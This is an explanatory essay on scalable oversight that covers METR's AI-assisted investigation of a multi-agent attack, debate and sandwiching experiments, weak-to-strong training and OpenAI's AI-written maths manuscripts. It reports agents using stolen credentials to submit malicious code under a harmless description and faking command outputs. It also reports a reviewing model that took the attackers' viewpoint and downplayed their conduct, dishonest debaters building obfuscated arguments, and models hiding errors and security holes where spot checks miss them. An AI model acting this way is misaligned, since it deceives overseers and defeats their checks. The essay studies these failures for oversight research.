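METR does not report what share of the record people read. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts, but an AI agent had usually selected those parts. They also read some random passages and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out.

The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much for the three investigators. They didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis on large joint projects and on how agents organized teams, two of the twelve behaviors.

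### What drops out on the way up

An exposed password in a log may seem too trivial to include in a summary until another agent uses the password two days later.

METR's investigators partly got around this by building a database of important messages. For each stretch of a transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. It also rated how much each message changed what its reader did next. A message that looked minor in its writer's transcript could therefore still be picked from the transcripts of agents who acted on it. A novel has no comparable record of which details affect later chapters.

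The investigators still mixed up a character, as the 2021 models often had. They took the name PHASEONE in the messages for a stage of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had been coordinating hundreds of others.

A summary of a pattern can be right even when many of the summaries it draws on are wrong, so errors don't always compound as they do when summarizing a novel. If a user has 300 interactions and 4% of the summaries are unreliable, the other 288 will still reveal a click farm. One of Clio's published summaries changed a request about video marketing into one about digital marketing, but the conversation still ended up in a sensible group, for social media captions. A single serious event is easier to lose, because one summary has to describe it correctly and every later summary has to keep it. This is a good reason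 to classify individual interactions too, as Anthropic's system can.

### Tracing a claim back to the record

A reader can trace a claim in Anthropic's reports back to its source, as with the 2021 tree. The citations make this quicker, since a reviewer who doubts a claim that a user is running a click farm can go straight to the cited interactions.

This works only for claims in the summary. The random sample that Anthropic's reviewers read can reveal omissions, but it will probably miss rare ones. Suppose 5 of a user's 500 interactions are harmful and the report mentions none of them. A reviewer who reads 20 of the interactions at random has about an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one.

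METR's investigators traced messages on the board back to their transcripts to check whether the transcripts were complete. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts and took a random sample of 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI later found six. The transcripts evidently covered a minority of the attack, so OpenAI provided a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI agent found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and the probable author of six more.

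This tested whether the source, rather than the analysis, was complete, but the same approach could test a summary. A person would pick random passages from the log, decide what in them mattered, and check whether the final summary included it. Like the 2021 rater, she would still need to know enough about the rest of the log to judge what mattered.

A log is also a less dependable source than a novel. A summary of *Pride and Prejudice* is wrong if it disagrees with the book, but a claim about an agent can match its transcript and still be false. Most of METR's transcripts were missing a little activity, and at least 96 contained false command outputs that the agents themselves had produced. The false outputs the investigators found were small, obvious tests. An earlier AI search for deception had missed all of them, and the later search that counted them missed at least one agent.

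### When the reader resembles the agents

GPT-5.6 Sol was reading about agents that included copies of itself, whereas the 2021 model, which misread novels, had no connection with the characters. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators couldn't use.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another AI agent, based on a similar model, review the case, it made the account worse by suggesting that the first analysis may have made the behavior sound *too* concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

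Anthropic's tools carry a similar risk because they use Claude to summarize conversations with Claude. If Claude doesn't recognize a request as harmful, it may carry out the request and then summarize it as routine. People provide some check on this. They reviewed 200 conversations, and their ratings of how concerning each one was had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. Using another company's model as a reader might also help, though models from different companies share some errors.

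The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They did find plain mistakes. One AI agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, which makes this largely an effort gap. It also says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

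The problem matters most for one of the more reassuring findings, that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The finding came from GPT-5.6 Sol's searches, and METR warns that it would have been hard to tell whether the model's analysis was misleading. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short post by the investigator from Redwood, repeats the finding and mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack. It doesn't mention that the same model also did most of the reading, which readers can learn only from the 91-page report.

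## Whether lessons about lack of time carry over to lack of skill

OpenAI's raters of novels, the judges of debates about hidden stories and METR's investigators all faced effort gaps. The harder problem is overseeing an AI system whose work people couldn't check even if they had decades to do it.

Lessons from judges who lack time plausibly apply to judges who lack skill, because both have to decide what to believe from a model that has more knowledge than they do. Long texts are convenient for testing an oversight method because researchers have to know when the judge was wrong, and people who have read the whole text can check her verdict.

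The argument's boldest claim is that a lack of skill can be turned into a lack of time. An expert's answer rests on reasons, which rest on simpler reasons. If these all end in steps that a layperson can check, she lacks only the time to check them all. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic described a similar hope, that any AI answer people rely on will ultimately rest on something a person fully understood.

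A person who can't program but has to judge a page of machine code could look up each instruction in a manual and see that it adds two numbers or copies one somewhere else. She could follow the whole program this way and still not realize that it sends passwords to a stranger. The rater who read about the torn glove had the same trouble, because she understood the passage but not why it mattered.

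### Splitting an argument into steps

Ought (2020), a nonprofit research lab, tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step of it. The lab prepared short arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews, which participants could not read. When participants had only the main claim, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels of supporting argument, their combined judgments were better than chance.

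This is encouraging, but anyone can read a movie review in a few minutes. The participants had the skill to understand the reviews but didn't have the text, so the experiment was another test of whether splitting up a task helps when the obstacle is effort rather than skill.

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tried harder material, including physics questions about icebergs and a ball on a string, which people debated before human judges. They found fixes for several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasion and ambiguous wording. They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step contains the mistake.

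A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing much. She picks a smaller claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that this claim supports her answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After ten such claims, a wrong answer will typically rest on about five false statements, and she doesn't need to know which ones they are. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

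An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one, because both may be long and depend on every step. Checking a few steps doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano also doubted that expert knowledge usually splits into steps that a layperson can check. Experts often trust a concept because it has worked in many past cases, and they may not be able to justify it from simpler principles. They can be right to feel 90% sure of an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. If so, more time won't always make up for missing skill.

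Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the difficulty they addressed is that a dishonest debater can easily make an argument that takes an honest opponent far more effort to refute. In their version, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. The estimator can cast doubt on an argument without finding the false claim. If ten claims each get a 50% chance, an argument that needs all ten to be true has about a 0.1% chance of holding up.

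*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the result as an analysis of the conditions under which such debates remain sound. One condition is stability: the conclusion can't depend on tiny differences in the estimates. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true. If each step is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, it is about 37% likely, and few judges could tell 99% from 99.9%. In Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which they thought was probably asking too much. The proof shows what debaters can do with stable arguments, but not how much of an expert's knowledge can be expressed as stable arguments.

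### Sandwiching, with two kinds of missing help

Sandwiching can test a gap in skill directly, because experts check the result. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed the method in 2021.

Her example was medical advice. A language model is trained on far more medical research than most people have read, along with plenty of bad advice from the internet. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice from it without consulting doctors or medical books. When they think they have succeeded, doctors check the results. If the method fails, the researchers change it and try again. The goal is a method dependable enough to use when no doctor is available to check.

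In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants lacked knowledge on one task, MMLU, a collection of exam questions at levels from high school to professional. The other task, the *QuALITY* story questions, limited their time to five minutes per question. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes.

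| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better on both tasks than the model alone and better than they did without it. Their margin over the model was similar on the two tasks. This looks like good evidence that what helps people who lack time also helps people who lack knowledge.

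The results for people's confidence are less encouraging. Bowman and colleagues measured the average difference between how sure people said they were and how often they were right. Using the model reduced this error from 17 points to 7 for the stories but increased it from 6 points to 12 for the exam questions. On the exam questions, people's average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, which was higher than their accuracy.

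One likely reason is that the story was on the screen. Participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up, or searched the story for a distinctive word the model had mentioned, such as "radium gun". They couldn't check an exam answer this way. They asked the same thing in different ways and looked for contradictions, but sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible.

The experiment was small, with five participants and 100 questions per condition in each task. The researchers left out one person from each group for doing too well without help. The one who excelled on the stories seemed to be a very fast reader, and the one who excelled on the exams good at trivia. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew it.

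### Knowing when to defer

Participants may have beaten the model on the exam questions without being good at judging its answers. Suppose a person knows 40 of 100 answers and guesses on the rest. With four choices per question, she gets about 55 right. The model gets 65 right and is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If she answers the 40 herself and copies the model on the other 60, she gets about 79 right.

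This works only while she knows things that the model doesn't. If a model with the same overall score got all of her 40 questions right and 25 others, together they would score 65, the same as the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy when they reanalyzed the 2022 data. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were also less likely to be right if they sent more than one message. A second dataset from the same researchers showed the same pattern. This suggests that careful questioning of the model wasn't the main source of the gain. It doesn't prove that people were simply deferring to the model, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations too.

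The number of messages made no difference on the story questions. The reanalysis therefore casts doubt on the result about lack of knowledge but leaves the result about lack of time mostly intact.

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on topics participants would know very little about. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew the model was usually, but not always, right.

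Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. If they had accepted the model's original answers, they would have been right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both sides beforehand seemed to help only when the model was wrong.

Some people caught the model's mistakes by getting it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this wouldn't work on a model that was consistently wrong or good at lying.

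In their second study, where research made people more confident even in wrong answers, 106 people had about 20 minutes to research each question online. They were right about 74% of the time, again close to the model's 75%. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study.

Ten people are too few to show that AI help did harm. But their results suggest that some laypeople could find the answers to some of these questions with enough effort. People who already have a plausible answer may spend that effort looking for reasons to believe it.

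*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that, in practice, the overseer is often someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. If that model is usually right, she has to catch its rare mistakes without rejecting many good answers.

### The same judges, with and without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of gap. They used language models as judges, most of them weaker than the advisers. In some tasks, the advisers had an article that the judge couldn't see. In others, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw the same material as the advisers but was less capable.

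The experiment covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. The advisers were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table compares debate with having the judge answer alone, without the article.

| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
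| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

Debate clearly helped when the judge didn't have the text, provided the judge wasn't too weak to follow the arguments, but it helped only a little or not at all when the judge lacked only skill. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges here, because Gemma 7B may have been too weak to use the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no skill gap to overcome.

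Debate can help more easily when the text is hidden from the judge, since even one genuine quotation gives her information she couldn't have had. Every judge did better when given the article than when given a debate, but a judge who lacks a skill can't be given an article that supplies it.

When the article was hidden, judges were also more accurate with more persuasive debaters, as Khan and colleagues had found with stories. On the other text questions, where nothing was hidden, accuracy changed little with more persuasive debaters.

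Debate had one advantage on both kinds of task. Kenton and colleagues looked at cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When a second adviser argued against that answer, judges were much more likely to notice if it was wrong, but also somewhat more likely to reject it if it was correct. Catching more wrong answers may justify losing some correct ones in training, where approving a wrong answer teaches the next model to repeat it.

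All the judges were language models, and the researchers didn't train any models for debate. They suspect that training judges to evaluate debates would help, since language models have had much more practice at answering questions directly than at judging debates. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a larger benefit for judges who lack skill, but so far debate has shown clear gains mostly when judges can't read the text.

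### Small models as stand-ins for people

Another approach is to test, without using arguments, what a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. Collin Burns, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones.

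In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that the larger model often did better than its smaller supervisor on a range of language tasks. But it improved very little on predicting which of two answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. He took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback won't keep working once models know much more than their raters. He called this an analogy rather than proof, because small models make different mistakes from people.

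Leike also described an experiment on making solutions easier to check. The researchers trained one model to solve grade-school math problems correctly, another to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small model to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. People became more accurate at judging the solutions as training went on, but they became less accurate when the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers.

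The math was so easy that the researchers had to limit people to 45 seconds. As a result, even a study about supervising more capable models used lack of time as a substitute for lack of skill.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the overseen system grows. According to Recchia and colleagues, more capable judges did better in its debates, while more capable debaters made no difference to how often judges won. But the questions were always equally hard. More capable judges may have known more of the answers, so the result doesn't show that they would be better at judging debates on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

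Experiments with answer keys are also limited because, as Leike points out, researchers will eventually run out of people who know enough to check the results. He suggests planting flaws for the overseer to find. Saunders and colleagues did this with summaries, so this part of the earlier work could carry over. But it is difficult to make planted flaws resemble the ones a capable model would produce.

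### Deliberate deception and disputed standards

The 2021 book models made many mistakes, but these did not appear to be meant to mislead the raters, and above the leaf tasks the models had little information they could have hidden from the raters.

Spot checks may be less useful with an advanced system than with one whose errors fall at random. When errors are random, a rater who checks a tenth of the claims in a summary will find about a tenth of the errors and can estimate how many remain. But a model that could predict which claims she would check could put its errors elsewhere. Leike gives the example of a model that slips small security holes into its code over many tasks so that it can use them later.

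Training can produce misleading work without the model planning to deceive anyone, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment with story questions. But researchers have less evidence about models that are trying to deceive. Kenton and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers.

People also agree more easily on what makes a good summary than on how an AI system should behave. Two people who had read the same novel usually agreed on which of two summaries was better, and they could settle many disputes by checking the book. But people can disagree about which chatbot replies are less offensive even after reading them in full, and more time or training won't necessarily resolve the disagreement. The studies with exam and story questions avoid this difficulty because each question has an answer key.

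### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, they cover 372 groups of related results and came from a test with about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

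People who want to check these manuscripts lack both time and skill. A specialist may be able to check a proof in her own field, given enough time. Experts usually take months or years to review major results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Even at one month per group, one mathematician would need 31 years to review the collection, and she would lack the knowledge to judge much of it. Someone with no mathematical training couldn't judge the proofs without first becoming a mathematician, however much time they had.

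OpenAI has translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This is close to the ideal way to split a problem, because checking the steps doesn't require understanding the idea behind the proof, and no step gets missed through fatigue. Barnes and Christiano had noted that with enough computing power to check every step of an argument, debaters can just write out the whole argument and run a checker over it.

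A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, but not that it is the statement mathematicians were asking about. If a definition is slightly too narrow, the computer may correctly approve a proof of an easier theorem. Someone who knows the field still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, though that is usually much less reading than the proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the check also can't establish whether a result is new or important.

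Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at the time of that report. For the rest, readers have to rely on people to check the proofs. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. The title gives 719 because of the three withdrawals. OpenAI had warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

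OpenAI also published shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups. Someone who reads only these is in the same position as the rater without the novel. Nobody has formally defined what matters in a proof or a book, so Lean can't check whether such an account includes the most important step.
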